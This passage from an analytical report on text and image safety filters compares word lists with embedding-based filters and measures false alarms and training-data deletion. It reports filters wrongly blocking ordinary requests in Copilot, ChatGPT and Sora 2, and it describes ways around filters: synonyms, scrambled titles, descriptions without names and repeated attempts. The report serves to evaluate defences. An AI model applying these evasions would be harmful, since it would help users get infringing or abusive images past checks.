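Latent Guard lost only about 8 or 9 points of detection in either group. CLIPScore and BERTScore also compare embeddings but did little better than chance on synonyms, so embeddings alone don't explain Latent Guard's success. A long prompt's embedding reflects all its words, most of them harmless. Latent Guard's extra layer learned which words to give weight to from the pairs of safe and unsafe twins. When the researchers left the safe twins out of training, the probability that the filter scored a random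 unsafe synonym prompt above a random safe one fell from 91% to 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

The general-purpose language model lost no accuracy on synonyms because it never used the list. But it took 0.383 seconds per prompt, compared with about a millisecond for Latent Guard with 578 concepts. Latent Guard is fast because it reuses the prompt embeddings that the image model has already computed and needs only a little further processing.

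Using the image model's own text encoder also helps the filter catch strange wordings that work on the model. If a wording gets an embedding close to "murder", the image model may well draw a murder, but the filter can also detect the similarity. If the encoder doesn't connect the wording with murder, the filter will probably miss it, but the image model is unlikely to draw a murder either. *F* therefore tracks *M* much more closely than it could if the filter compared spellings.

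Matching on meaning lets each entry cover more wordings, but it cannot make up for a concept that nobody thought to include. On Unsafe Diffusion, an older collection of prompts from real users, Latent Guard's accuracy was 0.794 with all 578 concepts on its list, 0.600 with half of them and 0.548 with a tenth. The ordinary word list scored 0.472.

Retests by other researchers are useful because developers have an interest in showing their own filter at its best. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) compares a word blacklist and Latent Guard with a filter of its own. On CoPro, 57% of the prompts that the blacklist flagged were unsafe, against 69% for Latent Guard. In three comparisons of accuracy, the blacklist scored between 0.588 and 0.613 and Latent Guard between 0.693 and 0.748. Latent Guard still did better, but none of these scores reached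 the 0.82 to 0.87 that Liu and colleagues had reported on CoPro.

### Descriptions without the name

A synonym replaces one expression with another, but a description can spread a character's features over a whole paragraph without using any word close in meaning to the character's name. The results for synonyms may therefore not carry over to descriptions, which CoPro was not designed to test.

He et al. found that DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character, but some descriptions of about sixty words still produced one. They give examples but no success rate for DALL·E 3. On Playground v2.5, where they measured success rates, five well-chosen keywords produced almost as many characters as a full description, and twenty produced more. Two ordinary words were sometimes enough for the most famous characters.

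An operator can't blacklist ordinary words, but might try to block combinations of them. The researchers collected fifty candidate keywords for each character, which make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most of these combinations would also match requests for something else. The operator would have to list combinations for every character and guess which ones the model associates with each.

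Some of these prompts come from people who are not trying to evade anything, such as a user who wants a superhero for a birthday card. If such a prompt produces a famous character, it is still an evasion under the formal definition, because it belongs to *M* and not to *F*.

Because descriptions are so hard to list, He and colleagues tried to reduce *M* instead. Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompts named them, and about 14 after a language model rewrote the prompts. The rewritten prompts that still produced a character contained an average of 0.67 keywords that often appear beside its name in captions, compared with 0.39 in those that did not.

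They then added a negative prompt, a second text that the image model steers away from as it removes noise. Combining rewriting with a negative prompt that contained the character's name and ten associated keywords reduced the number of characters generated to about four. On Stable Diffusion XL, the number fell from 33 to fewer than two, though a video model still produced about 11 of its original 28. The pictures still broadly matched the request, so a user who wanted a cartoon mouse got one.

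Negative prompts are a good use for a list of names, because the software can produce a different picture instead of refusing the request. But it must first identify the character to avoid, and the main experiments assumed that it could. When the user typed only a description, the researchers added the name to the negative prompt themselves, and the number of recognisable characters fell by more than half. A real service would need to recognise the character from the description, which again requires some form of matching on meaning.

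### Other languages

An English word list misses a blocked request translated into Russian unless someone has added the Russian words. Whether the translated request works depends on the model's training. An encoder trained mainly on English captions may respond only vaguely to a foreign word, while a multilingual one may treat it much like its English equivalent. Struppek and colleagues tested a version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages and found that it no longer had a significant tendency to link single foreign letters with cultural stereotypes. They recommend multilingual training to make image models more reliable, but it would also add many more prompts to *M*.

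Translating the list adds entries for every language, and a word can be harmful in one language and harmless in another. "Gift" is German for poison, and the English verb "die" is spelled like a German word for "the". The filter could detect the language first, but a prompt of two or three words may be too short for reliable detection. Matching on meaning with a multilingual encoder avoids separate lists, but only for languages that the encoder learned well. It is unclear how often translated prompts get through, because neither CoPro nor the tests on famous characters measured this.

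### Why a word list can also come first

A word list can outperform more sophisticated filters on some prompts. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts for unwanted images in 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos. They generated two pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompt as successful if either picture contained the unwanted content. Without a filter, 79.0% of the prompts succeeded. The table shows how many still succeeded with different filters.

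| Filter | Share of prompts that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Word list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Image classifier for nudity | 66.2% |
| General image classifier (Q16) | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

The word list was the best single filter, but Zhang and colleagues had built it from the prompts in the test. They had a language model pick out the risky keywords in each prompt, and for most categories they kept the twenty most frequent. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that occurred in the prompts. A list built this way would be expected to match most of the same prompts, and it matched 92.9% of them. The researchers had made their own list because existing ones did not cover all the categories, so an ordinary list would probably have done worse.

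The wording of the prompts also helped the list. A language model had polished them to make the unwanted content clear, and the instructions for writing the cartoon prompts were to include the character's name. The result mainly shows how well a list works when people say plainly what they want. For bloody images and drug crimes, a single keyword matched about 90% of the prompts. But even this tailor-made list matched only 69% of prompts in the miscellaneous category for illegal activities, where people can describe the same kind of scene in many ways.

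The comparison of filters also leaves out harmless prompts, so the table can't show whether the word list achieved its low figure without raising too many false alarms.

This test is better than CoPro in one respect. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced the unwanted content in trials with two image models, so each prompt belonged to *M* for at least one real model. Liu and colleagues mostly judged prompts by their text. When Zhang and colleagues ran older collections through eight image models, only 46% of the pictures from Unsafe Diffusion prompts and 32% of those from I2P prompts were risky. Some of the "unsafe" prompts that word lists miss in such tests would therefore rarely have produced anything unsafe.

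*M* also seems to grow as models improve. With no filter, 79.0% of the prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 92.3% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 90.3% on HiDream, another newer model. The researchers had used Stable Diffusion 3 to select the prompts, which biased the comparison against it, but they had not used HiDream. They suggest that better models follow detailed instructions more accurately. If so, an unchanged word list will miss more as the model improves.

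In attack tests, the word list and the text classifier had opposite weaknesses. Made-up words got past the list but seldom past the classifier, while metaphorical descriptions often got past the classifier. This is a reason to use both, though some prompts still got past all the filters combined.

The 92.9% detection rate here and the rate of at most 17% on synonyms in CoPro are not in conflict. If a fraction *w* of unwanted prompts use the listed words, the overall detection rate is

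*d* = *w* · *d*<sub>explicit</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *d*<sub>synonym</sub>.

A list that catches 91% of explicit prompts and 8% of prompts that use synonyms, rates consistent with the CoPro results for held-out concepts, would catch about 83% of unwanted prompts if nine in ten were explicit, and about 50% if only half were. The actual share of explicit prompts on a commercial service can't be estimated from either dataset, because neither is a sample of what people type there. That share probably falls once people know about the filter, because a refusal gives them a reason to try other words.

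### Press tests of Sora 2

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, and users quickly filled its app with famous cartoon characters. OpenAI then began blocking such characters unless their owners had given permission. 404 Media later tested what the service would block.

Sora 2 rejected a request that named Nintendo's game *Animal Crossing*, but it produced an accurate imitation of one game in the series when a reporter scrambled the title. It also rejected a request for the cartoon *American Dad*, but a description that left out the title produced a clip with the show's look and voices. A scrambled version of a well-known streamer's name produced a video of a man with similar hair, glasses and voice, though not a perfect likeness.

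These tests show that evasions existed, but not how common they were, because the article reports a few successes and no count of failed attempts. They are also weak evidence about word lists in particular, because 404 Media did not know how OpenAI moderated Sora 2 and OpenAI did not reply to its questions. A word list would be expected to block a name and allow a description, but a classifier trained mostly on prompts containing names could do the same. OpenAI has also described checks on finished Sora videos. If those checks covered copyrighted characters at the time, the clips must have passed them too.

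Users were posting successful prompts on a Reddit forum about Sora. Others could then reuse them, which raises the miss rate even if the list and the model stay the same. OpenAI's staff could also read the forum and block each prompt as it appeared, but only after it had already worked.

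## What word lists block by mistake

Operators who find that a word list misses synonyms and misspellings usually add them. Each new entry enlarges *F*, the set of prompts that the list matches. This helps if most of the newly matched prompts also belong to *M*, the prompts from which the model produces the unwanted concept. The rest are false alarms, *F* \ *M*. Operators tend to list the obvious words first, so later entries often have more innocent uses, and each one catches fewer prompts in *M* and adds more false alarms.

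### Words inside words, and words with several meanings

The best-known error of this kind is the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from opening accounts because its filter found an obscene word inside "Scunthorpe". A filter that searches inside words will also find "rapist" in "therapist". Matching only whole words avoids the problem, but some methods of catching disguised words bring it back. A filter that deletes spaces to catch words typed with gaps between the letters will find "penis" in "the pen is blue".

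Whole-word matching doesn't help when one word has several meanings. Entries for "shoot" and "kill" also block text about photographers shooting weddings and gardeners killing weeds. Listing phrases such as "shoot a man" instead would allow the text about weddings, but a small change in word order would then get past the list.

Other harmless prompts use a listed word in the sense the operator meant to block. A patient may ask about breast cancer, or a journalist may want a summary of a murder trial. Some groups have also reclaimed insults, such as "queer". Whether these words do any harm depends on who is writing and why, but a keyword filter checks only whether the word appears.

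Small error rates add up, even when each entry on the list looks reasonable. If each of 10,000 entries matches one harmless prompt in 500,000, and the entries rarely match the same prompts, the list blocks about 2% of harmless prompts.

### How many blocked prompts are harmless

On a hypothetical service, 1 prompt in 1,000 is unwanted, and a word list blocks 90% of the unwanted prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, the list blocks 900 of the 1,000 unwanted ones and 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 20,880 blocked prompts, or about 4%, are unwanted.

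In general, the precision of the list is

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of prompts that are unwanted, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Hypothetical case | Share of blocked prompts that are unwanted | Harmless prompts blocked for each unwanted one |
|---|---|---|
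| Starting case | 4.3% | 22 |
| 1 prompt in 100 is unwanted | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1 prompt in 10,000 is unwanted | 0.4% | 222 |
| The list catches 99% | 4.7% | 20 |
| The list catches 50% | 2.4% | 40 |
| The list flags 0.2% of harmless prompts | 31% | 2.2 |
| The list flags 5% of harmless prompts | 1.8% | 56 |

Catching more unwanted prompts barely raises precision, which would reach only 4.8% even if the list caught all of them. For half of the blocked prompts to be unwanted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one harmless prompt in a thousand. The 5% in the last row is the maximum share of test questions that China's standards allow to be wrongly refused.

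Suppose adding words to the list raises its detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. By the same arithmetic, the longer list catches 50 more unwanted prompts per million and blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, about 400 for each extra catch. An operator might accept that to stop sexual images of children, but probably not to stop images of a cartoon character.

False alarms are also spread unevenly across users, which an average of 2% doesn't show. A nurse or a crime reporter gets them every day, though most users may never get one.

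### Refusals in Copilot, ChatGPT and Sora 2

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), found a word list inside GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list had 1,170 words and was applied to both the programmer's text and Copilot's suggestions. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". He thought some entries were meant more to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text.

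Copilot stored the blocked words as hashes, which are codes people cannot read. Someone could recover a word by hashing guesses until one matched, but an ordinary user had no easy way to learn why the suggestions had stopped. GitHub gave up one of the main advantages of a word list, that anyone can look up the entry responsible for a block.

In a thread on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot stopped completing code that contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where software routinely sorts customers by age and gender. Another wrote that Copilot shut down on most of the affected files. These are users' own reports, but they show how one ordinary word in a file could repeatedly interrupt a programmer's work.

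Names cause similar trouble because many people can share one. In late 2024, ChatGPT returned an error when users asked about certain people. *There Are Certain Words That Will Break ChatGPT* (Shibu, 2024) listed five names that still failed, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. A sixth, David Mayer, had begun to work again, and ChatGPT now replied that the name was relatively common and could refer to several people. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, so the cause remains unconfirmed, though a word list would produce this kind of failure on exact names. Ars Technica pointed out that someone could stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by putting a blocked name on it.

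OpenAI's restrictions on famous characters in Sora 2 soon blocked harmless requests too. In October 2025, eight days after the launch, a 404 Media reporter found that the app refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, both in the public domain, and for Dracula in Paris (*People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*).

Blocking the name Winnie-the-Pooh is easier to defend than blocking Dracula. The original Pooh book is in the public domain in the United States, but Disney's later drawings of the bear are not. A model trained on pictures from the internet might well draw Disney's version when asked for Pooh, so blocking the name could prevent infringement. Dracula comes from an 1897 novel, and a vampire in Paris need not resemble the versions in later films.

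We also can't be confident that a word list caused the refusals, because OpenAI ran Sora 2 prompts through text and image classifiers. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* reported that some users called the app practically useless because it kept rejecting their requests, while others were already getting past the controls. The stricter filter was therefore wrongly blocking some requests and wrongly allowing others. How often it did either is unknown, and nobody can repeat the tests now that the app has closed.

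### The C4 web corpus

A user whose prompt is wrongly refused can reword it, but when a developer uses a word list to delete training text, the people who wrote it never learn of the deletion and cannot object. The best-studied example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot of the web and used to train the language model T5. They discarded every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The picture agency Shutterstock had compiled this list to filter search suggestions, where a false match removes one suggestion rather than a whole page.

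*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 made with and without the list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, or about 8%, but removed 21% of the text because the deleted pages were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages.

Long pages are more exposed because every word is another chance of a match. If a share *q* of the words in harmless writing is on the list, and the words occur independently, a text of *n* words has a probability of

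1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

of containing at least one. With one listed word in every 20,000, a 20-word prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a 1,000-word page has a 5% chance. A list that works tolerably well on prompts can therefore be much too strict for web pages.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 pages removed by the list into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, health, law or politics. This suggests that the list removed many respectable pages along with the pornography, though the remaining 69% were not necessarily harmless, since the list also includes slurs.

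They then searched for 22 kinds of reference to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went with deletion. Their measure was pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [ P(mention and deletion) / (P(mention) × P(deletion)) ],

which is positive when the two coincide more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with deletion. In a random sample of 50 pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but the losses still included much ordinary writing about gay people.

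The differences between dialects were larger. The researchers used a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to assign each page to its most likely English dialect.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages that the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build training sets from the web. They note that the C4 list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and that people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Hateful writers can also avoid the listed words.

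The figures in the table are not false-alarm rates, however. For any group of pages, the share removed is

removal rate = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*,

so it rises with the share of unwanted pages, π, as well as with the share of harmless pages that the list deletes, *f*. If the pages labelled African American contained more obscene spam than the others, a list that treated all harmless pages alike would still remove more of them.

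### What newer audits found

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same dialect model and found that the list had cut the pages labelled African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604. This is a loss of 37%, roughly in line with the earlier 42%. But when three native speakers of the dialect read a sample of the texts, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The share fell as the model's confidence rose, from 45% in the least certain group to 23% in the most certain. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Both removal rates therefore apply to pages with a certain vocabulary, many of which contain no recognisable African American speech.

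The list also removed many texts that the annotators rated inappropriate or stereotyped. However, they judged 29% of the labelled texts that remained in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, including some that contained listed words with asterisks in place of letters. The annotators often disagreed about what was inappropriate, so the percentages are rough.

The list also changed the grammar of the remaining text. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most frequently detected dialect feature before filtering but was far less prominent afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text would learn from a smaller, distorted sample of the dialect.

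Replacing the list with a classifier may not solve this. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 scored African American texts less favourably than White Mainstream English ones. They compared average scores, so the result shows the direction of the bias but not how many pages a developer would lose.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) studied whose mentions filters remove from training data. They surveyed 55 technical reports, then ran several filters on sentences naming real people from an August 2024 web snapshot. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

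| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The C4 list removed the most, but the gap between women and men was proportionally wider for two of the classifiers. With profanity-check, Western women lost mentions at about four times the rate of Western men, compared with less than twice the rate with the C4 list. Part of this was intended, since pornographic acting was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed.

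The most frequent matches also suggest plain mistakes. The top five for the C4 list included "dick", which is also a man's first name, and the top five for HateBase included "married to" and "of white". A sentence about someone's wedding could therefore count as hate speech. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check how many of the removed sentences were harmless, so their results do not give a false-alarm rate either.

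They deleted single sentences rather than whole pages, so if a medical article contains one listed word, the model can still learn from the rest of it.

### Sending matches to a second check

Much of this harm comes from letting the list make the final decision. An operator can instead use the list only to select items for a slower, more accurate check by a classifier, a language model or a person. A prompt about breast cancer then matches the list but passes the second check, and the model answers it.

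In the same hypothetical service, a second check might catch 95% of the unwanted prompts it receives and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 20,880 prompts that the list selects from each million, it would then block 855 unwanted and 999 harmless ones. Wrongful blocks would fall from 19,980 to 999, and the share of blocked prompts that are unwanted would rise from 4% to 46%.

The price is more misses. The second check never sees the 100 unwanted prompts that the list overlooked, and it releases 45 that the list alone would have stopped. If the two stages make their errors independently, the combined rates are

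*d* = *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> and *f* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>,

so detection falls from 90% to 85.5%. The errors may not be independent, though. A news report that quotes a slur could mislead both stages, in which case the second check would rescue fewer harmless prompts than the formula predicts.

Since a match no longer means a refusal, the operator can use a longer list. If the longer list caught 98% of unwanted prompts and matched 10% of harmless ones, the two stages together would catch 93.1% of unwanted prompts. They would wrongly block 4,995 harmless prompts per million, a quarter of what the original list blocked alone.

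The second check also takes time and computing power. At the speed of the language model in the Latent Guard study, checking a million prompts would take 106 hours. Checking only the 20,880 that the original list selects would take a little over two hours, and checking the roughly 101,000 that the longer list selects would take nearly eleven. Human reviewers would take far longer and would have to read users' private requests. Even if every harmless prompt eventually passes, people who use listed words more often will face more delays.

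The second stage reduces false alarms in the hypothetical case because a prompt is blocked only when both stages flag it. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which classifiers refuse some requests outright and a reasoning model can then block others. When either stage can refuse a request, the second catches some of what the first missed but adds false alarms of its own.

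Some companies let customers choose how strict the filter is. Slack gives administrators three settings for the content filters on its AI features, which are general filters rather than word lists, partly so that they don't block legitimate questions about company policy or security. An administrator who knows what colleagues ask about may choose a better setting than Slack could choose for everyone, but the lowest setting also turns these filters off for harmful requests.

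A second check on training data delays no user, and *Deep Ignorance* used one to screen documents. For C4, a second check would have covered only the 30 million pages that the list deleted instead of all 395 million. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 flagged toxic text without deleting it and used the flags later in development. That avoids losing harmless pages, but the model also learns from the harmful ones.

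## Deleting a concept from an image model's training data

Detectors make the same kinds of mistakes on training images as on prompts, but a developer may not discover these mistakes until after the model has learned from the images the detectors missed.

An image model can still produce a deleted concept in three ways. The detector used to find images of the concept may have missed enough of them for the model to learn it. The model may produce it by combining concepts that the developer kept. Or someone may fine-tune the model on new pictures of it. A better detector makes only the first of these less likely.

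### How many pictures a model needs

A detector doesn't have to find every picture of a subject if a model can't learn the subject from the few that remain. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training pictures of a subject, such as a person's face or an artist's style, that lets a model produce recognisable new pictures of it when a prompt names it.

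The ideal experiment would train many copies of a model, each on a different number of Van Gogh's paintings, to find how many a model needs before it can imitate his style. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a subject with 100,000 available pictures, so they compared different subjects within existing models instead. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical art styles and 400 modern ones, some rare in the training data and others very common. For each subject, they searched the captions for the name and used a recognition model to discard pictures that did not show the subject. On average, only 60% of the pictures with a matching caption showed the subject.

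They then generated 1,000 pictures of each subject and measured how closely these resembled the training pictures. They sorted the subjects from rarest to most common and used a statistical test for sudden changes to find where the resemblance jumped. Across three versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump occurred at between 200 and 600 training pictures of a subject, depending on the model and the kind of subject.

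If the training data contain *N* pictures of a subject and the threshold is *k*, the detection rate *d* has to satisfy

*d* > 1 − *k*/*N*.

The training data contains about 213,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style. A detector would have to catch 99.7% of them to leave about 600, or 99.9% to leave about 200. For a minor painter with 2,000 pictures, catching 70% or 90% would leave about the same numbers. Deletion is therefore much easier for obscure subjects, although the subjects companies most want to delete are often famous.

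These estimates assume that all subjects of one kind are equally easy to learn, so that one politician with 300 pictures can stand in for any other. They also assume that a model learns equally well from every picture, but it probably learns less from the ones a detector misses, which are more likely to show the subject in the dark, partly hidden or far away. The model might therefore not learn the subject even if the detector misses more than 200 pictures. The threshold applies to one face or one style, not to a category as broad as "child" or "person".

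### Combining what remains

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how small diffusion models combine the properties of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, making eight combinations. The researchers trained a model on only four of them, a large red circle and three shapes that each differed from it in one property, and then asked the model to draw the other four.

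With enough training, the model could draw combinations of properties it had never seen. It learned combinations that differed from a training shape in only one property sooner than it learned the small blue triangle, which differed from every training shape in at least two.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that the three properties were right:

*P*(all correct) = *P*(shape) × *P*(colour) × *P*(size).

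Raising each probability from 50% to 90% raises the score for the whole picture from 12.5% to 73%. The ability to combine concepts can therefore appear quite suddenly, even when the separate abilities improve gradually.

The same formula implies that a developer can prevent a combination by completely deleting just one of its parts, because the product is zero if any factor is zero. This is the reasoning behind Thorn's advice to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. A partial deletion that cuts one factor from 90% to 30% only makes the combination a third as likely, and a user can make up for that with a few more attempts.

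The shape models also needed considerably more training to combine a concept with others when it was rare in their data. So if deletion misses some examples of a concept, a model might still gain that ability, but later in training than it would have without the deletion.

Okawa and colleagues compare their work on shapes to neuroscientists' work on fruit flies, which can suggest hypotheses about human brains but not settle them. Large models combine concepts less predictably. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in another colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. A model can therefore recreate a deleted concept by combining others, but nobody can yet predict which combinations a large model will manage.

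### Finding the pictures of children

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested Thorn's advice in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They deleted pictures of children from two datasets, trained image models from scratch on what remained, and checked whether the models could still generate images of children. The law forbids making abuse imagery even for research, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in. The combination is harmless, and glasses can also make a person harder to recognise.

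They defined a child as anyone under 18 and counted both photographs and art, including pictures that show only part of the body. They included art because a model might take the shape of a child from a sculpture and combine it with the look of a photograph.

They tested more than 20 detectors, which used the caption, the picture, or both. One benchmark came from CC3M, a public collection of web pictures with cleaned-up captions. It had 10,000 pictures of people, of which 1,675 showed a child and 8,262 did not. The researchers left out the other 63 because the human labellers disagreed about them. The table gives the results for the word lists and some of the strongest alternatives.

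| Detector | Child pictures caught | Other pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, 2 terms, whole words | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Word list, 2 terms, substrings | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Word list, 211 terms, whole words | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| Word list, 211 terms, substrings | 40.9% | 6.9% |
| Word list, 556 terms, whole words | 46.0% | 6.7% |
| Word list, 556 terms, substrings | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Language model reading the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
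| Vision-language model examining the picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Vision-language model using picture and caption | 89.8% | 13.0% |
| The same, plus the 556-term list with substrings | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The shortest list contained only "child" and "children". The 211-term list added common synonyms and misspellings, and the longest added words with other meanings, such as "cub" and "puppy". Even the longest list missed 43% of the child pictures. A longer list can't find a child that the caption doesn't mention, and the caption of a family photograph on the web may give only the place where it was taken, whereas someone typing a prompt has to say what they want.

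With the longest list, substring matching caught 11 percentage points more of the child pictures than whole-word matching did, but it also wrongly flagged 18 points more of the other pictures. It finds "brat" in "celebration", for example, and "son" in "person".

Adding this list to the vision-language model produced the highest detection rate, 93.9%. On the benchmark, the list helped detect about 69 more images of children but also wrongly flagged about 1,800 more images without children, or about 26 for each additional correct detection. Creţu and colleagues accepted these extra errors because they wanted to give deletion the best chance of working.

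The other dataset, LAION-Face, had 34.3 million web pictures with faces. The best detector caught 92.4% of the pictures of children, but it relied on two commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run. The researchers instead used the combination they had chosen for CC3M, which caught 87.3% and took nine days on eight graphics processors. The choice of detector therefore depends partly on money, and developers have to compromise more with larger datasets.

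The following figures combine the researchers' estimates with some arithmetic.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before deletion | 2.27 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures showing children | 161,000 (7.1%) | 4.1 million (11.9%) |
| Pictures deleted | 617,000 (27.2%) | 9.2 million (26.7%) |
| Pictures without children deleted for each child picture deleted | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Child pictures left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
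| Share of remaining pictures that show children | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The CC3M estimate is that 41.9% of the pictures contain people and 16.9% of those, about 161,000, show a child. The detector found 93.9% of the pictures of children, or about 151,000, and missed 9,800. It deleted 617,000 pictures in total, so about 466,000 of the deleted pictures showed no child.

That ratio is worse than on the benchmark, where the detector wrongly flagged 1.8 pictures for each child it found. The benchmark contained only pictures of people, but more than half of the pictures in CC3M have nobody in them. If the detector's false-alarm rate for pictures of people was the same throughout CC3M, it also deleted roughly 190,000 pictures without people. Many of these probably had captions that matched the word list, such as captions about puppies. A developer who tests a detector only on pictures of people will therefore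 underestimate how much it deletes.

### What the filtered models could still draw

For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after deletion. They used the same data order and settings for both, so the deletion should account for nearly all the difference between the models.

The researchers trained only the denoising network, which generates the image, from scratch. As is usual for such models, they used a pretrained CLIP text encoder to process prompts. The deletion did not affect this encoder, which had learned from captions on the open internet and still had embeddings for words about children.

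Deletion had a large effect on the typical picture. People rated their confidence that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Their confidence was 2.4 points lower for the filtered CC3M model than for the unfiltered one, and 2.1 points lower for the filtered LAION-Face model than for its unfiltered counterpart.

A user who wants a particular picture needs it to appear only once, however. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or more as a success and worked out the average success rate *r*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is again 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or one minus the chance that all of them fail. It reaches 95% when

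*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts (a success rate of about 22% to 24%), and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9 (about 28% to 31%). Using software to search for more effective wordings reduced these to 9 and 7 attempts.

These are only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed. For a user to need 1,000 attempts, the success rate would have to fall to 0.3%, and the filtered CC3M model's rate was more than 70 times that. A detector that misses 6% of the examples is apparently far too inaccurate to reduce the rate that much.

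Creţu and colleagues propose a general standard for such defences. A developer first chooses how long a determined person should have to work, such as 20 years. The model meets the standard if

*t*<sub>adapt</sub> + *t*<sub>query</sub> × *Q* ≥ *t*<sub>max</sub>,

where *t*<sub>adapt</sub> is the time needed to alter the model, *t*<sub>query</sub> is the time needed to generate and check one picture, *Q* is the number of attempts, and *t*<sub>max</sub> is the chosen limit. With a closed-weight model, users usually can't alter anything, so *Q* has to be very large. With an open-weight model, altering it should take about as much effort as training a new one.

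This standard is more useful for identifying weak defences than for confirming strong ones. A defence that can be bypassed in twelve attempts is plainly too weak, but needing thousands of attempts wouldn't prove a model safe, because the testers might have missed a better prompt. Offenders may also be willing to spend days or use several accounts to make that many attempts.

Deletion had a larger effect than the number of attempts suggests, because it also made the people in successful pictures look older. Raters estimated their average age at about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. The researchers counted 15-year-olds as children, but if they had counted only pictures of young children, the filtered models would have needed more attempts. The shift may reflect composition, since a model trained on images of many adults and few children can more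 easily draw someone close to adulthood.

Both datasets are small by commercial standards, and Creţu and colleagues expect deletion to work less well on larger ones. If 7% of a collection of 2.3 billion pictures showed children and a detector missed 6% of those, about 10 million child pictures would remain. The LAION-Face model, which had more training data, was easier to misuse than the CC3M model. But LAION-Face also had a larger share of child pictures left, because the detector worked less well there, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the number of missed pictures or their share matters more. If the share matters more, deletion need not work much worse on a larger dataset.

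The stand-in also raises doubt because a child wearing glasses is a simpler combination than abuse imagery. The formula from the shape experiments suggests that combinations with more parts are harder for a model to produce. The researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to produce the two may differ, and that the law prevents them from checking. Their results are strong evidence that a filtered model can still produce images of children, but weaker evidence about how easily it could produce abuse material.

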